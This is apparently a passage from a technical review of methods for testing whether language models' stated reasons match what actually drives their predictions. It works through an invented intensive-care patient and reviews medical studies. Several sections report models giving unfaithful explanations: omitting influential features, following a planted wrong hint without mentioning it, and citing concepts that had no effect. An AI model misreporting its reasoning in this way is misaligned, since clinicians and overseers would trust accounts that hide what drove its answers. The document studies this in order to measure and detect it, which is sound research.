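**Adding up the answer's probability.** The model's answer is a class, such as disease or no disease, but it can write the same answer in several ways. TabSHAP therefore takes the ten most probable next tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds up the probabilities of those that mean the same thing. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.14, "No" 0.30 and "no" 0.06, with the remaining 0.10 on irrelevant words. The sums are 0.54 for yes and 0.36 for no. TabSHAP then divides each sum by their total of 0.90, which gives 0.60 and 0.40. If it tracked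 only "Yes", a shift in probability from "Yes" to "yes" could look like a change in the prediction.

**Comparing distributions.** TabSHAP measures the gap between the prediction *P* from the full record and the prediction *Q* from a reduced one using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *M* is the average of the two distributions, then:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ × sum of *P* × ln(*P* ÷ *M*) + ½ × sum of *Q* × ln(*Q* ÷ *M*)

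Each sum runs over the possible answers. Dividing by ln 2 puts the result between 0 and 1, and subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity score. When lactate is missing from the invented record, *P* is (0.60, 0.40), *Q* is (0.42, 0.58) and *M* is (0.51, 0.49). The divergence is 0.0163, or 0.0235 after dividing by ln 2, so the similarity is about 0.976. The scaled divergence for age is 0.0073. Lactate changes the probability 1.8 times as much as age does, but its divergence is 3.2 times as large because, for small shifts, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. This makes the strongest features stand out more.

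Thirteen features have 8,191 non-empty subsets. TabSHAP always runs the 13 subsets that leave out exactly one feature, then adds random subsets up to a cap of 800. A feature's raw score is the average similarity of the subsets that contain it minus the average similarity of those that don't.

**Rescaling.** Finally, the method subtracts the lowest raw score from every score and scales the results to sum to 1. Raw scores of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. This preserves the ranking, but the weakest feature always gets zero, and the final numbers don't show how much the features moved the prediction or in which direction.

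Chaudhary and colleagues describe TabSHAP's scores as a proxy for Shapley values, but the two would differ even without sampling error. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) shows that comparing averages with and without a feature over uniformly drawn subsets estimates a related quantity, the Banzhaf value. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) explains that Banzhaf values weight every subset equally and need not add up to the total effect. With ten features, nearly half the weight falls on subsets with four or five of the other nine, compared with a fifth for the Shapley value. TabSHAP always includes the records that lack one feature, so its scores aren't exactly Banzhaf estimates, but they are probably closer to Banzhaf values than to Shapley values.

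To test the rankings, Chaudhary and colleagues deleted features one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked the probability of the class the model had originally predicted. If a ranking is good, that probability should fall quickly. They compared TabSHAP's order with a random order and with an XGBoost model's order of feature importance. For the heart disease data, they plot the result as a curve and report that TabSHAP did better than both.

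That is encouraging, but the test favours TabSHAP because the method ranks features by what happens when they are missing, and the test then deletes them. The comparison also left out the ranking from single removals, which takes much less computation, so we can't tell whether the hundreds of extra subsets were worth running. XGBoost's order may have performed worse because the two models rely on different features. On the income data, their rankings had a correlation of about 0.65.

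### The number of model calls

Removing each of ten features in turn takes 11 runs per patient, including one with the full record. An exact Shapley calculation requires a run for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets of features. That is feasible for a few patients, but each additional feature doubles the number of runs, and 21 features would require more than two million.

AlMarri and colleagues had 21 features in their study of loans. They used a permutation method, which samples a few random orders instead of trying them all, and filled in each missing feature with values from five typical loans. They estimate the cost for one loan as:

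4 orders × (21 + 1) steps × 5 fill-in values = 440 model calls

The kernel method, a common alternative, fits a regression to the model's output on many subsets of the features. By their estimate, it would need about 5 × 21² = 2,205 calls per loan. For the 250 loans they explained, that is about 551,000 calls, compared with about 110,000 for the permutation method. The difference may be smaller, because they also say that the software makes about two evaluations per feature in each order. The permutation method would then need about 840 calls per loan, still well under half as many as the kernel method.

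The same formulas give these figures for the invented patient, with one run per record:

| Method | Calls for ten features |
|---|---|
| Remove each feature | 11 |
| Remove each feature and each pair | 56 |
| Permutation method, four orders and five fill-in values | 220 |
| TabSHAP | 416 |
| Kernel method, five fill-in values | 500 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 |

When the number of model calls is limited, removing each feature individually, and then a few groups chosen in advance, seems best for most purposes. The calls this saves can be used to repeat the tests.

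### Chance variation and unchanged repeats

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a change after removing a feature may have nothing to do with the feature. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in an AI agent that made a series of decisions about sixteen invented patients. They ran each unchanged case ten times, and the agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate was lowest for transfer to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for caution about controlled drugs (17.9%), for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If removing a feature changed 8% of such an agent's decisions, that alone would not be evidence of an effect.

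Nor would it be evidence of no effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no decision, the expected rate of changed answers is:

average rate in unchanged repeats + (change in the probability of yes)²

Suppose a model recommends intensive care in 70% of runs when the record includes insurance type and in 60% when it doesn't. Two runs on the same version of the record would disagree 42% of the time with insurance type and 48% without it, an average of 45%. A run with insurance type and a run without it would disagree 46% of the time. The ten-point shift in recommendations therefore raises disagreement by only one point, which is very hard to detect. Comparing the 70% with the 60% directly uses the same runs and is far more sensitive.

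The equivalent for a numerical risk is to run the unchanged record many times and calculate the standard deviation of the predictions. Suppose it is 0.03 for the invented patient, with or without the feature being tested. The standard error of the difference between two ten-run averages is then 0.03 × √(2 ÷ 10), or about 0.013. An effect of 0.06 or more would be clear, and one of 0.03 would be borderline. To separate an effect of 0.01 from zero at two standard errors, the researcher would need about 72 runs of each version. The order of features in the bottom half of a ranking will often be mostly due to chance.

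Averages over many patients vary less between runs than individual predictions do. Across the three runs by Zambrano Chaves and colleagues, the average error for each cancer type had a standard deviation of at most 0.02 years, compared with 0.23 years for individual predictions. Claims about what drove one patient's prediction therefore need more repeated runs than claims about a model's general pattern.

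Setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero reduces disagreement between repeated runs but may not eliminate it. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, it removed all disagreement in three of the four models they ran on their own computer, but runs of a model on a commercial service still disagreed in 2.3% of comparisons. The setting isn't available for reasoning models such as GPT-5.6-Sol. Taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the disagreement in the study's main model.

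The variation also depends on the predicted probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that variation from the computing process significantly affected word probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but had a negligible effect on those near 0 or 1. Predictions for borderline patients, which doctors might most want to question, may therefore need the most repeats.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026) reports the effects it measured, the variation across repeats in which nothing was changed, and the smallest effect it could have detected, all of which a reader needs to judge such an experiment. It uses the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices, for both versions of each patient.

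### Missing tests and impossible patients

Deleting a laboratory result also removes the evidence that a doctor ordered the test, which is itself a clue because doctors order tests when they suspect something. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common tests, the presence of an order was associated with survival, regardless of the result. When lactate is deleted from the invented record, a model could treat its absence as a sign that no doctor was worried enough to measure it. Some of the 0.18 might then come from the apparent lack of a test rather than the loss of the lactate value.

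How a prompt describes missing data can also change a prediction. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, asked language models to predict deaths among 500 coronary care patients from their laboratory tests. The prompts either left out tests that hadn't been done or listed them as "Not measured". Average accuracy barely changed. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the error score was 0.533 with the tests left out and 0.534 with them listed. But predictions for individual patients shifted in both directions, which average accuracy would not reveal. Some of these shifts may be chance, since each prediction was an average of only five runs. When the prompt explained that an unordered test can be a sign of a stable patient, the same model's error fell to 0.426, so how a model interprets missing tests depends partly on the instructions.

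Filling the gap with a normal value also gives the model new evidence. If a researcher replaces a high lactate with a normal one, the model has evidence that the patient is well. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) shows a similar effect in a system where a language model extracted findings from 1,200 invented emergency cases and ordinary code calculated risk scores from them. Asking a simulated clinician about every missing finding gave 99.4% accuracy. Treating missing findings as normal reduced accuracy to 91.2% and caused 8.5% of patients to be rated less urgent than they were.

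A reasonable check is to test each important feature by leaving it out, marking it as not measured, and replacing it with other values. If lactate ranks first each time, the choice of method hardly matters. If a feature ranks high only when marked as not measured, the model is probably reacting to the label.

Replacing one feature at a time can also produce records that could not exist. The loans that AlMarri and colleagues studied have both a grade, from A to G, and a sub-grade, from A1 to G5. Changing only one can create a grade A loan with sub-grade G5, and nobody knows how a model should respond to it. In the invented record, normal creatinine with almost no urine output is possible for a few hours but would be odd if it lasted much longer. The model's response to such a record may be poor evidence of how it treats real patients.

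Researchers can reduce contradictions in the altered records by changing related features together and by taking replacement values from real patients who are otherwise similar. But changing creatinine and urine output together can't show which of them the model used. Removing features avoids contradictions but produces strange records, especially with Shapley methods, where some of the 1,024 versions of the invented patient contain little more than a temperature and an insurance type.

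## Scoring a stated list against measured effects

The experiments on the invented patient measured the effect of every feature, and the model's list includes five of those features. A faithfulness score expresses the comparison between the list and the measured effects as a number. Researchers have proposed many such scores, and the same list can score high on one and low on another even when both use the same measurements.

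### False claims and omissions

A plain list can include features that had no effect on the prediction, and it can leave out features that did. If a researcher counts a feature as influential when its effect reaches some threshold, two shares capture these errors:

share of stated features with an effect = influential features on the list ÷ all features on the list

share of influential features stated = influential features on the list ÷ all influential features

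When features are removed one at a time and the threshold is 0.05, the influential features are lactate (0.18), age (0.10), insurance type (0.08) and blood pressure (0.06). The model stated five features, including three of these. Its precision is therefore 3/5 (the share of stated features that are influential), and its recall is 3/4 (the share of influential features that it stated). By this standard, creatinine and respiratory rate are false claims, and insurance type is an omission.

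Changing the length of the list can easily raise one share while lowering the other. A list containing only lactate would score 1 of 1 on the share of listed features that are influential, but 1 of 4 on the share of influential features that are listed. A list of all ten features would score 4 of 10 and 4 of 4. Researchers should therefore report both shares and say whether the prompt fixed the length of the list. Here the model had to name five features when only four were influential, so it could score at most 4 of 5 on the first share.

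The scores also depend on the threshold. Blood pressure has a measured effect of 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.013 after ten runs of each version, so its effect is clearly different from zero but not clearly above the threshold of 0.05. A threshold of 0.07 would exclude it and change the scores to 2 of 5 and 2 of 3. It is best to choose the threshold before measuring anything, perhaps as the smallest change in risk that a doctor would care about.

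The way of measuring the effects can change the verdict just as much:

| Test of influence | Stated features with an effect | Influential features stated | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal, at least 0.05 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 | Insurance type |
| Same, but Shapley values for the kidney features | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 | Insurance type, urine output |
| Same, but kidney features removed as a pair | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Insurance type |
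| Alarm for risks above 0.50 stops | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |

In the second row, creatinine and urine output each have a Shapley value of 0.07, so creatinine is no longer a false claim, but urine output becomes an omission. A full calculation would also use Shapley values for the other eight features, which might change their status. The third row treats the kidney features as one item and counts "creatinine" as naming it. The last row counts only changed answers, so the omission of insurance type no longer appears. The Causal Faithfulness Score, which Bolla and colleagues used for medical exam questions, also counts only changed answers.

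The model's list beats chance by one feature both when it scores 3 of 5 and when it scores 4 of 5, so the rise is less impressive than it looks. On average, a random list of five features would include two influential features when there are four, and three when there are six.

Which row is correct depends on the purpose. Listing creatinine is false if it means that the predicted risk would have been different without that value, but true if it means that the model used information about the kidneys. The finding that the model omitted insurance type is firmer because it appears in all three rows that measure effect size.

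### Removing or keeping the whole list

A researcher can also test the list as a unit. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that mark the passages supporting their answers, proposed two scores that are still standard. Both use the probability of the answer the model originally gave. For the invented patient, that is the predicted risk:

comprehensiveness = *r*(full record) − *r*(record without the stated features)

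sufficiency = *r*(full record) − *r*(record with only the stated features)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the stated features. Sufficiency, despite its name, is better when low, because a low score means those features alone produce nearly the same prediction.

Suppose the effects of features add when a researcher removes up to five together, except that the kidney pair has its joint effect of 0.14. Removing the model's five stated features then lowers the risk from 0.60 to 0.22, so comprehensiveness is 0.38. Keeping only those five lowers it to 0.49, so sufficiency is 0.11. Most of that 0.11 comes from removing insurance type.

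These scores drop only slightly when a model lists features that have no effect. If the model had listed heart rate and white cell count, which have no effect, in place of respiratory rate and creatinine, comprehensiveness would have fallen only from 0.38 to 0.34. Opposite effects can also cancel. If one stated feature raised the risk by 0.10 and another lowered it by 0.10, removing both would leave the risk unchanged, even though the model was right to name them.

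The two scores can also disagree because of how a model combines features. If either of two features is enough, as with the kidney pair, naming only one gives good sufficiency for that information but poor comprehensiveness. The scores reverse if the model needs both features together. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the two scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

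Both scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. In DeYoung and colleagues' tests on film reviews, words selected by the LIME method scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, while randomly selected words scored 0.058 and 0.330. For a patient's record, the equivalent is to draw many random lists of five features and count how often one scores better than the model's list.

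### Area over the perturbation curve

Comprehensiveness for the whole list ignores the order in which the model ranked its features. To take account of it, a researcher can remove the features cumulatively, starting with the first, and average the falls in the prediction. This average is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = (1 ÷ *K*) × sum over *k* = 1 to *K* of [ *r*(full record) − *r*(record without the top *k* features) ]

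For the model's order of lactate, blood pressure, creatinine, respiratory rate and age, the cumulative falls are 0.18, 0.24, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.38, and the AOPC is 0.266. Moving age to second place and creatinine to last would raise the AOPC to 0.31, because a ranking scores higher when the most influential features come first.

The average fall in output is hard to interpret alone. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two simple models that each add up four weighted features. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Each model's features are removed in their true order of importance, so both rankings are perfectly faithful. The first model's output falls by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second's falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second model scores higher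 only because it relies on fewer features.

On real data, Edin and colleagues found that the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first but poor for the second. They found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared models by their scores in this way.

Their remedy is to rescale the score between the lowest and highest values that any ranking could achieve for the same model and input:

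normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

The lowest possible value for five removals from the invented record is 0.02 and the highest is 0.338, so the model's ranking scores (0.266 − 0.02) ÷ (0.338 − 0.02), or about 0.77. Finding the exact limits for a complete ranking of ten features requires predictions for all 1,024 versions of the record. Edin and colleagues also offer a faster search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step.

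### Weights and directions

When the model gives weights, the usual score is the correlation between those weights and the measured effects. In the earlier example, the five listed features have weights of 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 points, in order, and the other five have zero. Over all ten features, the Pearson correlation between these weights and the single-removal effects is 0.75, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

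Most of the 0.75 correlation comes from lactate. The correlation over the other nine features is only 0.33. Irrelevant features also raise the correlation, because each one adds a point where the stated weight and measured effect are both zero. Adding twenty more features to the record that the model ignored and gave no stated weight would raise the correlation to 0.83, although the model would have made the same mistakes.

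A rank correlation limits the influence of a single large effect. For the five stated features, the rank correlation between their order in the list and the order of their measured effects is 0.30. Because this score covers only the stated features, it doesn't reflect the list's omission of insurance type. A rank correlation over all ten features would include insurance type, but the order of the weakest features is mostly noise.

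Correlation also ignores the absolute size of the effects. A model that claimed exactly half the true effect for every feature would score a perfect 1. If the stated weights have a defined unit, such as percentage points of risk, a stricter score is possible. Shanklin and colleagues describe one, called infidelity:

infidelity = average over edits of (change implied by the stated weights − actual change)²

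If the model states that removing lactate would lower the risk by 0.20 and the actual fall is 0.18, that edit contributes a squared error of 0.0004 to the infidelity score, where lower is better. Infidelity can rank explanations differently from comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Direction needs a separate score, because several of the common measures of effect have no sign:

agreement in direction = stated directions that match the measured ones ÷ features tested

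A model scores 5 out of 5 for the invented patient if it answers "raised" for all five of its stated features. This score is weak evidence, because every feature with a measured effect raises this patient's risk, so "raised" could never be wrong. Creatinine's measured effect of 0.01 could also be due to chance. A fairer test would use only features with clear effects, include patients with reassuring values, and compare the model with a rule that always answers "raised".

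### Concept-level faithfulness

These scores assume that someone has already matched the explanation to features and measured the features' effects. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does both for questions written in prose. It works on concepts, such as "the patient's vital signs upon arrival", each of which may cover several words or numbers.

A second language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, lists the concepts in each question and assigns them to broad categories such as symptoms or clinical tests. It then rewrites the question once for each concept, either removing the information or replacing it with a plausible alternative. Each rewrite is meant to read like a real question, unlike text with words deleted. The model under test answers each version 50 times.

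The effect of a concept is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's answers to the edited and original questions:

effect = average over edits of [ sum over answers of *Q* × ln(*Q* ÷ *P*) ]

Here *P* is an answer's probability for the original question and *Q* is its probability for the edited one. For the invented patient, removing lactate would give 0.066 and removing age would give 0.020. Like the divergence in TabSHAP, this measure grows roughly with the square of the change in probability when the change is small, and it doesn't show the direction of the change.

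Fifty answers give a noisy estimate, so Matton and colleagues fit one Bayesian hierarchical model to the whole dataset. Each estimate draws partly on data about related effects. If clinical tests usually have large effects on the answers, the model will estimate a large effect for another clinical test from less evidence. The model shares information about the size of effects within a category, but not their direction, because a test result might favour one diagnosis in one question and a different one in the next. It may therefore understate a large effect in a category where most effects are small.

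GPT-4o also reads the explanations and records what fraction of them imply that each concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score for a question is the Pearson correlation between these fractions and the estimated effects. A model scores well if it often cites the concepts that have large effects in that question and seldom cites the others. A second hierarchical model estimates the average of these correlations. A single correlation across all the concepts in the dataset could be misleadingly high for a model that mentions more concepts in questions where all of them have large effects but ranks them wrongly within every question.

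The medical test used 30 questions about patients from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions:

| Model | Faithfulness | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

All three scores are probably above zero, so the explanations gave some information about what drove the answers, but much less than a reader might assume. The intervals are too wide to rank the models, all of which are now more than two years old.

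One question describes a 19-year-old with anorexia who collapsed at cheerleading practice, and asks for the best long-term treatment. Claude's explanations never mentioned that she was alert and oriented on arrival, yet this concept had the largest effect on its answers (0.32). When the researchers removed it, Claude's preferred answer changed from cognitive-behavioural therapy to inpatient psychiatric care. All of its explanations mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. Relying on her mental state may be sensible, as Matton and colleagues note, but a reader would not learn of it from the explanations.

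The same question shows a weakness of the method. Every explanation cited the patient's anorexia, but removing it had an effect of 0.04 or less on all three models. This may not mean the explanations were false, because the question also says that the patient refuses meals and insists she is overweight. As in the kidney example, a model could infer the removed information from what remained. Replacing the diagnosis would help, because a new value would contradict that inference instead of leaving a gap. However, Matton and colleagues used only removals for the medical questions because they judged that the clinical meaning of altered values would be too hard to assess. Testing related concepts together, which they suggest for future work, seems the better solution here.

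GPT-4o also made errors when rewriting, in about 10% of the 50 edited medical questions checked. One edit removed the word "man" but left "he" and "his", so the patient's sex was still obvious. An error like that makes a concept look less influential than it is.

### Older tests and their successors

The counterfactual test of 2023 inserted a word into the input and counted a failure if the answer changed but the explanation did not mention the word. A model could pass by mentioning every word in the input. *The Probabilities Also Matter* replaced this with the correlational counterfactual test, which correlates the size of the shift in the model's probabilities with whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Mentioning every word no longer helps, because a high score requires mentioning influential words more often than unimportant ones.

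Siegel and colleagues later simplified the test by recording only whether the answer changed. Their phi-CCT is the correlation between whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the edit. It predicted most of the variation in the older score and does not require access to the model's probabilities.

The original pass-or-fail design is still used in a version for models that process images, and *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) identifies another flaw in it. Only a changed answer can count as a failure, so the score is high whenever answers rarely change. If 4 of 100 insertions change the answer and the explanations mention none of those 4, the score is still 0.96. The paper therefore also reports how often explanations mention the insertions that changed the answer (0 of 4 in this example).

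CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank proposed in 2024, compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation, rather than looking for mentions. This avoids interpreting free text, but the word "lactate" can influence an explanation that doesn't include lactate as a reason. For a stated list of features, comparing the list with measured effects is more direct.

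### Predicting the model's next answer

A different kind of test asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. The predictor, a person or another language model, sees a question and the model's answer, then guesses its answer to a follow-up question:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

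Suppose a doctor sees the invented record, the model's prediction of 0.60 and the five stated features, and is asked what the model would predict without the insurance type. Insurance type isn't on the list, so the doctor would probably say 0.60, but the model predicts 0.52. If asked about removing lactate instead, the doctor might correctly expect the prediction to fall, but perhaps could have predicted this from medical knowledge alone. The list should therefore get credit only if doctors predict the model's output better with it than without it.

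The results with language models as predictors are mostly positive. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also reports the gains described above as a proportion of the possible improvement, with values from 11.0% to 36.5%. Weak models explained themselves poorly, but beyond a modest level of capability, larger models were not consistently better.

Explanations seem to help people much less than they help language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions that required some general knowledge. With explanations, a weaker language model's accuracy in predicting the answers to follow-up questions rose by about 0.31, and a stronger one's by about 0.15. The accuracy of 28 people predicting GPT-4's answers rose only from 0.614 to 0.634, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, while their average confidence rose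 from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The explanations made people much more confident but hardly any more accurate, which would be a bad combination in a hospital. The effect on people's accuracy ranged from a fall of 0.02 to a rise of 0.06, depending on the type of follow-up question. The language models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so testing models is a poor substitute for testing doctors.

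A second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared explanations that models wrote with sentences reporting measured importance. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation given to the predictor | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
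|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with the largest measured effect | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Word or phrase with the largest measured effect | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Model's explanation written after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning written before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Naming the most influential sentence was far more useful than the explanation a model wrote after answering. The reasoning that models wrote before answering was more useful still, but this does not establish that it was faithful. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy at predicting Llama's answers by 24.0 points, and its accuracy at predicting the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage that would help predict any model's answers. The rest may reflect something specific to Llama.

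The main weakness of simulatability as a test of faithfulness is that an explanation can help by teaching the predictor about the subject, or fail to help because the predictor could already guess the answer. Giving some predictors a different model's explanation is a useful control. When the explanation is a list of features, the follow-up questions should also change features the model did not list. Otherwise, the test will miss features the model used but left out, such as insurance type.

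### Behaviour and internal computation

All of these tests compare a model's words with its outputs. Critics can object that this shows only whether the model is consistent, whereas faithfulness originally meant accurately describing the reasoning behind a prediction. Parcalabescu and Frank raise this issue in the title of the paper that introduced CC-SHAP, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. *From Plausible to Actionable* goes further and argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves, partly because the tests assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. That assumption is hard to apply when even one model gives different answers to the same input.

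Random variation is the easier part of the objection to address, because researchers can repeat the runs. The rest of the objection is correct, though limited. Creatinine's effect of 0.01 shows that the prediction did not depend on having that value, but it does not show that the model ignored it. None of these tests could confirm a rationale that described a sequence of steps, such as recognising shock first and then considering the kidneys.

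A stated list of important features is usually a claim about the model's behaviour. A doctor who reads that lactate mattered most will want to know whether the predicted risk would be lower if the lactate result were wrong. Changing the lactate value and running the model again answers that question, however the model works internally. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats an explanation as a claim that experiments on the input can test. In one of its examples, 26 of 30 responses from the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", 1 of 30 responses did. This is good evidence that the names caused the error, although nobody traced how.

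Looking inside the model is not yet a better way to answer such questions. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of a model's response and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. They then let it use three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. None of the tools improved its predictions, or those of models from OpenAI and Google. The tools' descriptions often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. The study excluded methods that alter the internal activity, which might do better.

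Shanklin and colleagues offer a reasonable way to approach the dispute. They argue that "faithfulness" leaves several choices open, including how to interpret an explanation as a claim about the model and which comparisons are relevant to that claim. In their view, anyone measuring faithfulness has to justify these choices by how the explanation will be used. For a list shown to doctors, the relevant comparisons are realistic changes to a patient's record, so a score based on them is appropriate. It is harder to investigate whether a model secretly recognised that it was being tested, because there may be no clean edit to the input that would settle the question.

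## What tests of stated reasons have found

Few studies have run these tests on medical tasks. In two that did, removing something a model had cited changed its answer only about a tenth to a quarter of the time. Those figures are hard to interpret, because an answer can change by chance, and removing a real reason may not change the answer if other clues in the question can replace it. The clearest evidence of unfaithful explanations comes from a simpler experiment, in which researchers added a wrong hint to medical questions. All three models usually followed the hint, and two of them never mentioned it.

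### Removing cited concepts from exam questions

Bolla and colleagues tested six models on 150 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, three to five key factors, one of five answers, and a confidence score. The researchers describe the model as answering first, but *Beyond Accuracy*, a companion paper by the same team (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), gives the order as reasoning, factors, then answer.

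The researchers then removed the cited concepts from the question one at a time and asked it again. Their Causal Faithfulness Score is:

CFS = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer ÷ all cited concepts

If the answer is whether the alarm for risks above 0.50 goes off, the invented patient's list scores 2/5, or 0.40, because only removing lactate or age stops the alarm.

The reported average score over all models and questions was 0.233, which means that fewer than 1.2 of every five cited concepts changed the answer. The paper does not explain why the six models' individual scores average slightly higher, at about 0.25. The score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues call this a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts, then justify them with plausible clinical language.

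One of several reasons to doubt that reading is that some of the cited concepts were not in the question. The paper's worked example concerns a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o mini cited five concepts, including DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. Neither appears in the printed case, because the model inferred both from the findings. Bolla and colleagues nevertheless count both as concepts whose removal changed the answer. If the printed case is complete, there was nothing to remove, and the new answer probably differed by chance. Leaving those two out lowers the example's score from 3/5 to 1/3.

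Matching labels to text could also cause errors in the other direction. "Congenital dysmorphic features", another of the five, is not a phrase from the case either, so a person or program had to decide that it meant the jaw and the palate. The paper does not explain how the researchers made such decisions for up to 4,500 cited concepts. A program that searched for the exact label would often remove nothing and record the concept as unimportant.

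### How much of the score is chance

Bolla and colleagues asked every question ten times, unchanged, at a temperature of 0.7 and recorded the fraction of runs that gave the same answer. But they did not use these repeats to estimate how much of the Causal Faithfulness Score is due to chance.

If a model gives its most common answer in 92% of runs, a second run can match the first at most 92% of the time, so at least 8% of unchanged reruns should give a different answer. The third column below gives this rough estimate for each model, assuming that the removal tests used the same temperature.

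| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Expected change with nothing removed | Answer changed after a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | at least 8% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 28% | at least 17% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 33% | at least 8% | 14% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 13% | at least 9% | 14% |
| MedGemma 27B | 23% | at least 4% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 28% | at least 27% | 51% |

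Chance could account for practically every changed answer from OpenBioLLM, but removing concepts probably did affect the answers from DeepSeek and MedGemma. Averaged over the six models, chance alone should change at least 12% of answers, about half the rate for removals. The true share of concepts that mattered could therefore be well below 23%, but subtracting one rate from the other wouldn't give that share, because removing a concept can also make an answer more or less stable.

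The paraphrase results suggest the same thing. GPT-4o mini reworded each question three times, with instructions to keep all the clinical details, and the rewording changed about 22% of answers. For three of the models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a cited concept did. Some paraphrases may have lost information. In the published example, the version that changed the answer refers only to "distinct facial features".

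Purkayastha and colleagues made a third kind of edit to the same 150 questions, adding an opening phrase about the patient's race and sex, which changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers. This edit also caused problems, because the phrase often gave the patient's age as 45 regardless of the case. In one question, a 45-year-old white male "presents with" a 25-year-old woman. Still, three quite different edits changed the answer at similar rates, so the models' sensitivity to any edit may explain much of the effect.

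Unstable answers could also produce the study's best-known correlation, the rank correlation of −0.466 that Bolla and colleagues report between answer consistency and the Causal Faithfulness Score. The correlation is therefore poor evidence for their warning that a model that always gives the same answer may be relying on a stable shortcut, though the warning may be correct. Suppose that no cited concept had any effect. A question that always got the same answer would score 0, while one whose most common answer appeared in 60% of runs would score at least 0.40 on average. The correlation would be strongly negative even though every explanation was equally unfaithful.

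The gap between correct and wrong answers has the same problem, since models' answers presumably vary more on questions they get wrong. So does the gap between easy and hard questions. MiniMax, for example, scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. The researchers could check this with their existing data by comparing each model's answers after a removal with its ten answers to the unchanged question.

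### Other clues can hide real reliance

Chance makes cited concepts look more influential than they are, while redundancy has the opposite effect. Exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model can often use the others when one is missing, as with creatinine and urine output in the invented record.

Counting only changed answers makes this worse, since removing a concept can greatly lower a model's confidence without changing its answer. Matton and colleagues' concept-level method would detect such a shift. Correct answers may therefore have scored low mainly because their questions contained plenty of evidence. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant cues can distort the score and suggest removing several concepts together.

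They also report that symptoms were the least faithful category: 19.2% of 156 cited symptoms changed the answer, compared with 31.8% of 170 anatomical concepts. They advise clinicians to be cautious about explanations based on symptoms. But symptoms may simply be easier to infer from the rest of a case than anatomy is.

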